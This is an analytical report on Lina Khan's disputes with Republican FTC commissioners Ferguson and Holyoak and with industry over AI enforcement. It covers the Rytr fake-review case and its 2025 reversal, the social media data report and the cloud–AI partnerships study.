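# Lina Khan's disagreements with Republican commissioners and industry over AI enforcement

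## The FTC's powers over AI and the two sides' starting positions

Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, from June 2021 to January 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Congress passed no general law on AI before she left, so Khan used the FTC's existing powers against AI companies. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported some of this work and opposed some of it. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025 and reversed some of Khan's work. Technology investors and Republicans in Congress attacked Khan, while some populist conservatives (Republicans who favour strong action against large technology companies) praised her.

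Both sides at the FTC agreed that existing law applies to AI companies as it does to any others. They disagreed about how far that law extends and whether Congress should add to it.

### What the FTC can do without an AI law

Most of the FTC's power over AI comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices and unfair methods of competition, without mentioning any particular technology. The FTC's overview of its powers (2025) defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. For AI, that mostly means false advertising. The law firm Orrick's summary, *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024), includes a case about a company's broad claims for an "AI lawyer".

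The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no false statement. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. The standard AI example is the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In remarks transcribed by the FTC (2024), Khan said the chain used facial recognition so recklessly that innocent people were accused of shoplifting. Shoppers can hardly avoid the cameras in a store. The last part of the test leaves the most room for argument because it requires weighing a tool's usefulness against the harm it does.

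Many of these cases never reach a judge because the company settles by accepting a consent order, which binds it without a court ruling on whether it broke the law. The company admits no liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC normally takes public comments for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final, and after that each breach can bring a civil penalty. The 2024 settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, was a consent order. Since no court tests the legal theory in a settlement, a commissioner's dissent may be the fullest argument against it on record.

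The FTC can also compel companies to supply information for a report rather than a lawsuit, in what is called a 6(b) study, named after a section of the FTC Act. Companies that don't comply face a penalty for each day of default. In December 2020, under the first Trump administration, the FTC sent 6(b) orders to nine social media and video companies, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok's operator, ByteDance. The report came out almost four years later, and Ferguson set out his views on AI in his statement on it.

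### Khan's case for acting early

Khan set out her argument in a guest essay for the *New York Times* in May 2023. Her main worry, as Fortune (2023) summarised it, was that the gains from AI would go overwhelmingly to a handful of powerful companies. She drew this lesson from social media, where officials had held back while the industry grew. CEI's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence*, a hostile article from a free-market think tank, quotes her as writing that social media's technologies "ended up concentrating enormous private power over key services". MediaPost's *FTC Chair Warns Of Dangers Posed By AI, Calls For Timely Regulation* reported her warnings that AI could also "turbocharge" fraud and make discrimination easier.

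Khan drew on older history when she opened an FTC summit on AI in January 2024. She said US Steel, Alcoa, IBM, AT&T and Boeing had all argued that their market power was good for America, and that officials had often agreed. She used Boeing as a warning. The government backed its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, and she quoted the head of United Airlines blaming that deal for Boeing's later decline. Her history is selective, since nobody can know what social media or aircraft manufacturing would look like if regulators had moved sooner. But it explains her urgency. If an industry's structure forms within a few years, an agency that waits for settled evidence of harm will act only after that structure is in place.

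She watched the industry's inputs most closely: chips, cloud computing and data. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, explained at the same summit that several companies offer AI models, but three dominate the cloud services those models run on, one dominates the design of the most advanced chips, another dominates their manufacture, and only one makes the lithography equipment needed to manufacture them. Companies that supply these inputs can favour their own products or raise prices for the companies that depend on them. At the summit, Khan opened a 6(b) inquiry into whether partnerships between AI developers and the big cloud providers gave dominant companies undue influence or privileged access.

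Khan's best-known line was that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", which Ferguson did not dispute. But she also wanted to align liability with "capability and control", a more ambitious principle that meant looking upstream for whoever drives or enables the lawbreaking and is best placed to stop it. The FTC's robocall cases had reached past the telemarketers to the internet phone companies that carried their calls, and she wanted that experience to inform the approach to AI. She conceded that how AI liability would eventually work was an open question. As a remedy, she also wanted companies to have to delete models as well as the data they had collected unlawfully. The upstream principle can make a toolmaker liable for what its customers do, and the Republicans objected to that in the Rytr case.

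The main steps of her AI programme were these:

- Early 2023: Khan and her fellow commissioners voted to set up an Office of Technology, which had hired a dozen technologists by the following January.
- April 2023: Khan said publicly that the FTC already had authority over AI applications. Later that year the agency sent OpenAI a 20-page investigative letter, as CEI recounted with disapproval.
- December 2023: the FTC announced the Rite Aid order, which bans the company from using facial recognition tools.
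- January 2024: the inquiry into AI partnerships began. Later in the year the FTC sent 6(b) orders on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set prices for individual customers.
- September 19, 2024: the FTC released the social media report.
- September 25, 2024: the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a set of actions against five companies that, according to the law firm Davis Polk, had allegedly used AI to "supercharge" deceptive or unfair conduct. Rytr was one of the five.
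- January 2025: in Khan's last days as chair, the FTC published its report on AI partnerships and referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department.

### Ferguson's answer

Khan had no Republican colleagues for the first year of this work. The FTC has five seats, of which one party may hold at most three, and both Republican seats were empty from spring 2023. Holyoak, previously solicitor general of Utah, and Ferguson, previously solicitor general of Virginia, filled them in spring 2024. Khan and her fellow Democrats Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya held the other three. Two commissioners cannot stop a case that three support, but they can publish their reasons for opposing it. Republican objections about speech began before Holyoak and Ferguson joined, and Christine Wilson, then a Republican commissioner, raised them in a 2022 statement.

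All the commissioners voted to issue the social media report, though two dissented in part, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the scale of the companies' data collection alarming and supported a comprehensive federal privacy law. He disagreed with the majority about targeted advertising and, at greater length, about AI.

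Ferguson objected above all to the call for new law. The FTC staff report *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024) said that self-regulation was failing and that legislation and regulation were "badly needed" to keep the companies' AI systems from causing unlawful discrimination, error, addiction and other harms. Ferguson replied that consumers already had contract, tort and civil rights law, along with statutes on credit reporting and equal access to credit. The report had named no gap in those laws. He argued that it should usually make no difference whether software or a person makes the offending decision.

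Ferguson had a point about discrimination, because the FTC staff did not show where a victim's lawsuit would fail. They did find that most companies reported no outside audit of their systems, and that at least one did not test for bias at all during the study period. They also found that users often did not know an automated system had made a decision about them, and could not see or correct the information behind it. A right to sue is of little use to people who don't know about the decision. The staff agreed with Ferguson that current law applies to AI, and listed nine federal bodies that were already applying it. The two sides disagreed about whether that law is enough. Neither document does much to settle the question, because the staff never outlined the statute they wanted and Ferguson never tested existing law against the practices they had found.

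Ferguson also thought it was too early for comprehensive AI legislation. It might be appropriate one day, he wrote, but neither the people building AI nor those who would regulate it really understood it yet. He warned that hasty rules would stifle innovation, entrench the large technology companies and send developers to other countries, perhaps hostile ones. He considered the loss of developers a grave danger because many people believed that artificial general intelligence, a machine matching the full range of human reasoning, was close, and he wanted the United States to build it.

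He cited no evidence for these predictions and did not explain how rules entrench incumbents. The usual argument is that a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a start-up can. FTC staff thought the danger of entrenchment came from too little intervention. They wrote that access to large amounts of user data can help companies in digital markets, including AI, build "competitive moats" against rivals. Both accounts could be right about different rules and different companies. Ferguson, much like Khan, hoped that AI would bring the incumbents some competition. He wanted to enforce existing law when illegal conduct involves AI "no differently than when it does not", which is nearly the same as Khan's position on exemptions.

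Ferguson's objections about speech rest on a looser reading of the report. The staff had criticised recommendation systems that favour whatever holds users' attention, citing evidence that dangerous online challenges can do this well and a Surgeon General's advisory on children's mental health. Ferguson likened this criticism to blaming a florist for selling roses on Valentine's Day. He took the staff to be asking platforms to show "quality" content instead, and he recalled that when platforms last made such judgements, they removed dissenting views on Covid-19 and suppressed reporting on Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election. But the staff used "quality" when describing what a few companies said they already did, and complained that nobody could tell how the companies defined the term or how much weight they gave it. The staff did not recommend that platforms favour "quality" content,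 and they added a note that they did not address or endorse moderating content on the basis of political views.

The staff also reported that some companies had groups of ethicists, social scientists and engineers working on bias and fairness, while others had none. They said it was often unclear whether anyone had to follow the groups' advice. Ferguson read this as a call for more such teams with binding authority over the business. He called them AI safety groups and described them as rebranded diversity bureaucracies that push political bias into products. His main example was Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced images of a Southeast Asian woman as pope and of people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google apologised and suspended some of Gemini's functions.

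The Gemini episode shows that a company can build a demographic preference into a product and get absurd results. It is weaker evidence about who was responsible. Ferguson relied on press reports that Google had spent years assembling teams to reduce offensive outputs and improve representation, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Gemini is also an image generator, while the staff were writing mostly about systems that rank posts and target advertisements. Some of the bias testing they described, such as checking that cameras worked for users with darker skin, was more modest than anything Ferguson had in mind. The staff recommended more rigorous and consistent testing, but they did not ask companies to give ethics teams a veto.

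Ferguson also objected to the agency making recommendations, even ones he agreed with. He wrote that suggestions from an agency that can seek injunctions and penalties are not friendly, and that a company reading what it "should" do will hear a threat. The staff had said in a footnote that ignoring a recommendation was not necessarily an unfair or deceptive practice, but he thought the coercive implication was still clear. Holyoak shared these misgivings and also suspected the report of encouraging platforms to disfavour certain viewpoints. Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, answered that the report did not encourage this, and that Congress and the public were entitled to hear from the agency's privacy experts after a publicly funded study.

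Khan then invited colleagues who worried about corporate censorship to back the FTC's work against monopolies and illegal acquisitions. She wrote that the power to censor comes from centralised control, because when a few executives run the main platforms they decide whose views people hear, and a concentrated market is easier for a government to co-opt. In a footnote, Ferguson agreed that weak competition contributes to online censorship and that the risk merits aggressive antitrust enforcement, but he doubted that enforcement would be enough. He wrote that doubling or tripling the number of executives who make these decisions might change little if they all still faced the same groupthink in Silicon Valley and the same pressure from government, activists and the press.

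## The Rytr case

On September 25, 2024, six days after the social media report came out, the FTC announced five cases under Operation AI Comply. It reported that the commissioners had approved four of them unanimously. The fifth, against the writing-tool company Rytr, passed 3–2, with Ferguson and Holyoak opposed.

The unanimous cases concerned companies that had allegedly misled their own customers. Three had promised easy income from online shops that supposedly ran on AI. The fourth, DoNotPay, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that its website credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that a high-school student had written for a blog the paper hosted. He also noted the allegation that DoNotPay's employees had never tested the legal documents it produced. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and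 to stop claiming that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence. Ferguson was "happy to vote" for the case. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) wrote that people can benefit from AI only if they can trust what companies claim about it, and Khan joined her statement.

Ferguson wrote separately to distinguish holding AI companies to ordinary standards of honesty from regulating AI as such. He thought the Rytr case did the latter, since the FTC did not accuse Rytr itself of misleading anyone.

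### The tool and the charges

Rytr's writing assistant offered 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts, story plots and, from April 2021, a "Testimonial & Review" option. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user picked a language, a tone and a level of creativity, typed in a few keywords and received up to three reviews to copy. Users could pay $29 a month to remove the free version's cap on output. The software made up details that the user had not supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and got a review in which a delighted dog owner said their pet now shed less and had a shinier coat.

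The FTC counted 24 subscribers who each used the option to generate more than 10,000 reviews, 114 who generated more than 1,000, and 630 who generated more than 100. One subscriber produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and a third produced hundreds for garage door companies in thirteen cities. A subscriber who signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

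It is hard to think of an honest reason for most of that. But the FTC did not identify any published reviews. It also did not say how many people in total had used the option or how many reviews they had generated, so readers of the complaint can't tell whether the heaviest users were typical.

The majority charged Rytr with unfairness and under "means and instrumentalities", the theory that a firm breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. On unfairness, the majority argued that fake reviews cause shoppers to waste money and honest businesses to lose sales, that shoppers can't tell them from real ones, and that no benefit outweighs the harm. Much of the case depended on the factual claim that the review option had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", or practically none.

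The settlement, which the FTC described in the Federal Register (2024), barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose. The company had already dropped its review-generating option. It paid nothing and kept its other tools.

### Khan's defence of the theory

Khan had made her own case for the theory seven months earlier, when the FTC finished a rule against impersonating governments and businesses and proposed extending it to anyone who supplies the means for such a scam. She argued that generative AI lets scammers work more cheaply, more precisely and on a much larger scale, and she applied her upstream principle to the developers of their tools. For example, she said a developer whose software is designed to make deepfakes of tax officials would also be liable if it knew or should have known that scammers would use the software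 to deceive people about their taxes.

The argument is strong for fraud at scale. An agency that pursues scammers one at a time will catch few of them, while a single developer can stop all of them by changing its product. Fake reviews are also hard to detect. Truth in Advertising (2024), a watchdog group that supported the case, wrote that consumers, honest businesses and even regulators find it nearly impossible to tell which reviews are fake. Rytr could see in its own records that one account had generated 83,000 reviews of moving services, while a review site would have seen only scattered posts by apparent strangers.

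This also partly explains why the FTC had no published review to show. However, the agency had some of the generated text and the names of some of the businesses, and it did not mention searching review sites for matches.

Paul Lekas, head of public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, accepted Khan's hypothetical but argued that it didn't support her position on Rytr. He said her imagined tool exists to deceive, so it fits the way the FTC has always applied the theory, whereas people could also use Rytr to write honest reviews. He was right that the two cases differ, but Khan's example also depends on what the developer knew or should have known. The majority never explicitly alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, what its customers were doing.

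The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2024) tried to fill that gap by arguing that Rytr knew some customers had generated thousands of reviews for the same products, and must have known that its software invented personal experiences. If that is right, Khan had a better case against Rytr than the one the FTC filed.

### Ferguson's dissent

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) started from the definition of deception. The majority had identified no misleading statement or omission by Rytr itself, so the deception charge depended on how far the means and instrumentalities doctrine extends.

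He traced the theory to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case. A clothing company had falsely labelled its goods as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false. The Court held the company responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

Ferguson found two traditional types of liability in the later cases:

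- **Deceptive products:** a company supplies something that is inherently deceptive, or that has no purpose except to help someone break Section 5. His examples were mislabelled art and the punch boards that manufacturers made for shops running illegal lotteries.
- **Deceptive marketing material:** a company makes false claims to someone else, who repeats them to consumers. This happens in pyramid schemes, where the people at the top never meet the public.

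He argued that Rytr fitted neither type. It had made no false claims, and a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. If possible misuse were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be breaking the law too. He found the same limit in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), a copyright case in which the Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for customers who copied television programmes unlawfully, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses.

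The comparison with pencils is the weakest part of the dissent. The majority had argued not just that the review option could be misused but that it had hardly any other use, and Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the case if that were true. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's software also supplied the false details, such as a dog's shinier coat, and the user only had to copy them.

His stronger argument was that the majority had asserted this claim without proving it. If the tool were good only for false reviews, he wrote, one would expect the FTC to have found at least one that someone had used. He thought the honest use was obvious, since many people find reviews hard to write and can correct a draft before they post it. Consumer Reports replied that an honest customer would have to replace most of the invented details with real ones, which leaves little reason to use the tool. It also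 found that Rytr's website had described four steps for making a review, none of which was editing.

Ferguson accepted that a supplier is liable, even if its product has honest uses, when it "knows, or has reason to know" that a customer will use the product to deceive people. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a firm that passed off other clocks as the clockmaker's own. An appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about this and did nothing. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that file-sharing companies could be liable for their users' copyright infringement if they distributed their software to promote infringement, even though the software had lawful uses. Ferguson also pointed out that the FTC under Khan had added a knowledge requirement to its impersonation proposal after commenters warned that the first version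 would apply to unwitting suppliers.

He was inconsistent about how much knowledge he required. He began with "has reason to know" but concluded that the government must show that the defendant "knew". The difference matters for Rytr because the FTC would have struggled to prove that anyone at the company knew what the customer with 83,000 reviews of moving services was doing, but could more easily have argued that somebody should have asked.

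His last objection was that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the inputs of speech as well as speech itself, and he cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink. He wrote that Rytr's product helps people speak "quite literally", and that the majority's theory would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it. Consumer Reports answered that nobody has a First Amendment right to deceive consumers. That answers the objection for fake reviews, but the ban also covered drafts for honest customers. The seriousness of the constitutional problem therefore depends on how many honest customers there were, which the FTC had not established.

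### Holyoak's dissent

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) is mainly about the unfairness charge. Holyoak argued that the injury was speculative because the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews and assumed that customers posted them unread. She asked why Rytr would offer up to three versions to compare if it meant customers to do that. However, three versions are also convenient for someone who wants to post three fake reviews. In a footnote, she accepted that several of the high-volume examples seemed "likely to have been fake if used".

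But Consumer Reports pointed out that a practice can be unfair if it is merely likely to cause injury. It cited an experiment by the British consumer group Which?, in which inflated reviews and ratings made people significantly more likely to choose a product that Which? had told consumers to avoid. The experiment is good evidence that fake reviews harm shoppers who see them, though it doesn't show how many of Rytr's drafts shoppers saw.

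Consumer Reports also had a precedent that neither dissenter discussed. Qchex sold a service for creating checks without making sure that customers controlled the bank accounts they drew on. The FTC sued Qchex for unfair practices and won. People have honest reasons to create checks, so the case suggests that a toolmaker can be liable for leaving out reasonable safeguards even if its product has a legitimate use. The comparison is imperfect because fraudsters had actually used Qchex to draw checks on other people's accounts. Still, a charge that Rytr had failed to limit or monitor bulk generation would have been easier to defend than a claim that the tool was practically useless to honest people.

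Holyoak also complained that the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. In her view, it saved time and might have produced honest reviews that people would otherwise never have written. Even a wrong draft could help, she argued, because someone who read that a dog shampoo reduced shedding might remember that their own dog had shed more and say so. Truth in Advertising doubted that such customers existed, since consumers have no economic reason to pay for help with honest reviews and Rytr advertised mainly to businesses. But Rytr had a free version, and its paying customers got all 43 options together, so an honest reviewer would not have had to pay extra.

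She also thought the ban was too broad even if Rytr had broken the law. It covered any review-writing service, including one redesigned to ask customers about their experiences and add nothing to their answers. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups that supported the case wanted Rytr to also restrict output when a prompt was clearly meant for generating reviews in bulk. Without the ban, that restriction would have addressed the 83,000 reviews of moving services and not affected people drafting honest reviews. The FTC (2024) replied to the groups that the ban was already "appropriately broad".

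Holyoak's most general objection was to making law by settlement. She wrote that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies read the settlements and change their behaviour. Some lawyers did treat the Rytr settlement as relevant to other companies. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* advised any company that provides services to third parties, with or without AI, to review the case closely.

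### Four products compared

Both sides would have agreed about most products. The table applies their reasoning to four, including Rytr.

| Product | Honest uses | The majority's reasoning | The dissenters' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor | Nearly all | Lawful | Lawful, unless the seller knows or has reason to know that a buyer will use it to deceive |
| Punch board for illegal lotteries | Practically none | Unlawful | Unlawful |
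| Rytr's review option | Disputed | Unlawful | Lawful on the facts alleged |
| Tool sold expressly for fake reviews | Practically none | Unlawful | Unlawful for Ferguson; Holyoak might still want proof of injury for an unfairness charge |

The technology trade group TechNet feared that the FTC would target word processors and graphics editors next, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*. In letters to critics including TechNet and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the FTC said that the case was "narrowly focused" on its facts and that merely offering a review-writing service was not illegal. That should have reassured makers of word processors, but it was less helpful to AI developers because the FTC did not say which fact had made the difference: the invented details, the unlimited output or the customers with tens of thousands of reviews.

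General chatbots are harder to judge. ChatGPT wrote five fictional reviews of a jeans seller for Lekas and ten fake reviews of a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington for Consumer Reports. Consumer Reports thought ChatGPT's developer should take some precautions but would fare better under the unfairness test, since a general tool has many more benefits and policing every misuse of it costs more. The distinction is reasonable, but it means a company could face a ban for offering a dedicated review-writing feature while a rival's chatbot produced the same text on request.

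The two sides disagreed about Rytr largely because they made different assumptions about facts that the FTC had not collected. The legal test also leaves room for disagreement. Ferguson wrote of products with "no purpose apart from" breaking the law, but Holyoak cited an appeals court ruling against punch boards that were "designed and used primarily" for lotteries. Under the second, looser wording, the FTC might have won by showing that most of the reviews were fakes meant for publication. The 24 heaviest users alone generated at least 240,000 reviews, which is some evidence of this, but the FTC did not say how many reviews all users generated.

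### The reversal

The three Democrats made the order final in December 2024, and it lasted a year. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July. Under the plan, the FTC had to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the FTC also had to check investigations from the Biden years for theories of liability that would have the same effect. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identified this as the agency's first action to carry out the plan. Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, a fellow Republican, were the only commissioners in office, and they voted 2–0.

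The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopted the two dissents. The Commission recognised at least three situations in which means and instrumentalities liability may apply: a supplier provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break Section 5. It found that the complaint described none of these, because the complaint gave the number of reviews customers had generated but did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use. It also found that the unfairness claim did not adequately allege likely injury or properly weigh benefits. The Commission concluded that an order not based on a violation protects nobody, so any burden it puts on innovation is undue.

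The legal criticism is mostly sound, but the two commissioners overreached in places. They wrote that the complaint itself acknowledged an honest use, "creating an editable first draft of a review". The paragraph they cited says only that the service produces genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, which the majority had meant as an accusation. They also offered no evidence that the order had held back Rytr or anyone else. Nobody argued for keeping the order, because Rytr consented to its removal just as it had consented to the order itself. Holyoak had objected to settling legal questions without a court, but the reversal also did this.

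Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, defended the decision in the agency's announcement. He said that condemning a technology because someone might misuse it was inconsistent with the law and "ordered liberty", and that the agency would pursue fraud and "tangible consumer harm". Critics saw the decision as a favour to the industry. Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's AI director, called it "a green light for scammers" in the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025).

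Winters overstated it, because posting fake reviews remained illegal under a rule the FTC had finalized in August 2024. Reed Smith noted that the agency announced ten warning letters about fake reviews about half an hour after the Rytr announcement. But those letters deal with reviews already published, and Khan had wanted to stop fake reviews by acting against the company that made them easy to produce.

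## The AI partnerships report and Khan's critics and admirers outside the FTC

The commissioners split along party lines in the Rytr case, but all five voted to publish the FTC's staff report on AI partnerships, which came out on January 17, 2025, three days before Khan's time as chair ended. The report covered deals in which the three largest cloud providers had financed two leading AI developers. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

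### What the staff found

Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported that Khan was looking for evidence of Microsoft, Google and Amazon demanding cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for investment. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) described versions of all three. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Some agreements gave the provider exclusive or preferential treatment, along with board seats or consultation rights that might let it influence the developer. The providers also received significant equity and a share of revenue, and the deals left open the possibility that they would buy the developers outright.

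The staff called the cloud commitments "circular spending". If a provider invests a billion dollars and the developer must spend most of it on the provider's servers, much of the money comes back to the provider as revenue. The staff thought providers might use this arrangement to limit their potential losses. The headline investment also overstates how much the developer can spend elsewhere.

The developers got discounted computing power and access to the provider's customers, among other benefits. In return, the providers could get intellectual property, financial figures and data on how the models performed. Some agreements let the companies place engineers in each other's offices, and some partners planned to design chips together. All three providers also build their own AI models, so each was financing a possible competitor while learning a great deal about it.

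Section 5 of the report listed three "areas to watch". A provider might limit the computing power available to developers other than its partner, and the deals could also affect who can hire scarce engineers. Exclusivity terms and technical barriers could make it hard for a developer to move to another cloud. And a provider could use what it learned from its partner to build competing products.

The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they warned that not every term appeared in every partnership. They also combined or anonymised details to protect trade secrets. Khan was firmer in the FTC's announcement, saying the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of key AI inputs" and expose sensitive information. The contract terms make those outcomes possible, but the staff had excluded the deals' actual effects on competition from the report's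 scope.

She later added an argument about efficiency in a February 2025 *New York Times* essay prompted by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model rivalled American ones at much lower cost. In *Lina Khan on AI and More* (Krugman, 2026), she told the economist Paul Krugman that a company that sells cloud computing may not want AI models to use less of it. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and former partner at Google's venture capital arm, thought she had drawn the wrong lesson from DeepSeek. He suspected that American export restrictions had forced the company to economise, and said nothing stopped American firms from doing the same. Khan's point about incentives is plausible, but one cheap model from China can't show that cloud providers were holding efficiency back. Providers could also benefit from efficiency, since they have to buy the chips and cheaper models might bring them more customers.

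### Why both Republicans dissented in part

Ferguson supported publication because he thought the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He repeated the warning from his statement on the social media report that the FTC should not "charge headlong to regulate AI". But he also wanted the agency to make sure that Big Tech did not control AI developers to blunt what might be the most serious challenge yet to its dominance.

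These two aims are hardest to reconcile in the partnerships. A developer may need a cloud company's money and servers to become a serious competitor, but the same deal may give the cloud company a say in how hard the developer competes. Ferguson did not explain how the FTC should tell a helpful investment from a controlling one.

He dissented from Section 5 because he considered it speculation. The FTC had finished the study in under a year and had looked at only three partnerships. He accepted that speed might have been necessary in a fast-moving industry, but he thought it ruled out broad conclusions. He wrote that readers should skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

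Ferguson was right that the study could not support predictions about the whole industry. But Section 5 of the report made few predictions; it named three risks that follow from the contract terms and said they could be analysed with traditional antitrust tools. Ferguson did not call any of these risks implausible, and an agency that wants to be a "vigilant competition watchman", as he put it, needs some idea of which risks to look for.

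In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) also welcomed the new detail and rejected Section 5. She raised her own concern about speech. Platforms can use generative AI to moderate content without users noticing, and she wrote that some companies offering cloud services for AI had shown they were willing to censor certain viewpoints. She wanted a future study to examine whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict what consumer products output.

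Holyoak's question is reasonable, since a supplier's contract can shape a product without the public seeing the terms. But she did not identify a contract that had done this. Her suggestion was at least as speculative as the section she dissented from, in which the staff reasoned from agreements they had read.

### What became of the concern about partnerships

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs read the two Republican statements as a sign that the new administration would look closely at Big Tech's role in AI. Seven months after the partnerships report came out, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain.

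Officials in the new administration gave different signals. Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that antitrust enforcement suited AI better than early regulation (Vasant, 2025, *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool*). In January 2026 Ferguson announced that the FTC would investigate "acquihires", as the Democratic senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal noted in a letter to both agencies. These deals, in which a large company hires a start-up's key people instead of buying the start-up, can avoid merger review. Khan had a similar concern about the partnerships, that a big company could gain much of what an acquisition would bring without making one.

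The White House was less concerned. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quoted Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, as saying that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now". He pointed to at least five leading AI developers that kept overtaking one another. The think tank ITIF (2025) had similarly argued to Congress that the partnerships give start-ups patient capital and help them grow.

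Baasch offers good evidence of competition between models, but less about the few cloud providers that supply the developers. The FTC had studied the relationship between those providers and the developers. ITIF addresses that relationship, but the benefits it describes could coexist with the risks in Section 5.

### Republicans in Congress

Congressional Republicans mostly attacked Khan over issues other than AI. At her House Judiciary Committee hearing on July 13, 2023, they focused on her merger cases and the FTC's investigation of Twitter. But news of the OpenAI investigation broke the same day, and Dan Bishop, a North Carolina Republican, asked what authority the FTC had for it. The agency had asked OpenAI in a letter about false and harmful statements that ChatGPT made about real people, and Bishop said defamation was normally a matter for state law.

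Khan answered that defamation was not a focus of FTC enforcement, but that misusing people's private information to train AI could be unfair or deceptive. She said the agency looked for substantial injury, which could take many forms. The privacy argument was easier to defend because the FTC has brought privacy cases for decades. Her answer did not fully address Bishop's challenge, since the agency had also asked about the false statements.

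Republicans in Congress had a more developed complaint about AI and speech, though they aimed it mainly at the Biden White House. Holyoak cited two of their reports in her statement on the partnerships. In the first, from April 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused online service providers of using broad terms of service to silence conservatives. In the second, from December 2024, House Judiciary Republicans wrote about what they called the federal government's attempt to control AI "to suppress free speech". Holyoak used the second as evidence that AI companies had made commitments to the administration about how they would build or use their systems. Her proposal to look for speech restrictions in business contracts applied that concern to competition policy.

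Industry and its allies also argued that strong enforcement would make the United States lose its lead in AI. At an antitrust conference in April 2024, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, warned regulators not to "fight the last war", according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*. Google was fighting antitrust cases at the time. Khan, speaking across the street, said technology companies were trying to "dazzle" policymakers with what AI could do.

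In a fuller answer, Khan told an audience to be wary of "national champion" arguments, which hold that a country should protect its biggest companies so that they can beat foreign rivals (Fortune, 2024). She pointed to the 1956 antitrust case that forced AT&T's Bell Labs to license its existing telecommunications patents without royalties. Several studies found that innovation increased afterwards. This is better evidence than her Boeing example because the licensing applied to a known set of patents, and researchers could follow what other companies did with them. It supports opening up a dominant company's technology, but it doesn't help an agency judge when a young AI company has become dominant.

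### Investors for and against her

The best-known attacks from investors were also about mergers more than AI. In July 2024 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, said on CNN that Khan was waging war on American business and that he hoped Kamala Harris would replace her. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and had co-founded Inflection AI. The FTC was examining a deal in which Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff.

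Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI start-ups, complained the same month that the government was stopping large companies from buying small ones. Venture investors often make money when a big company buys a start-up they have backed, so a strict merger policy hurts them directly. Their firm separately objected to AI enforcement in its letter to the FTC about Rytr.

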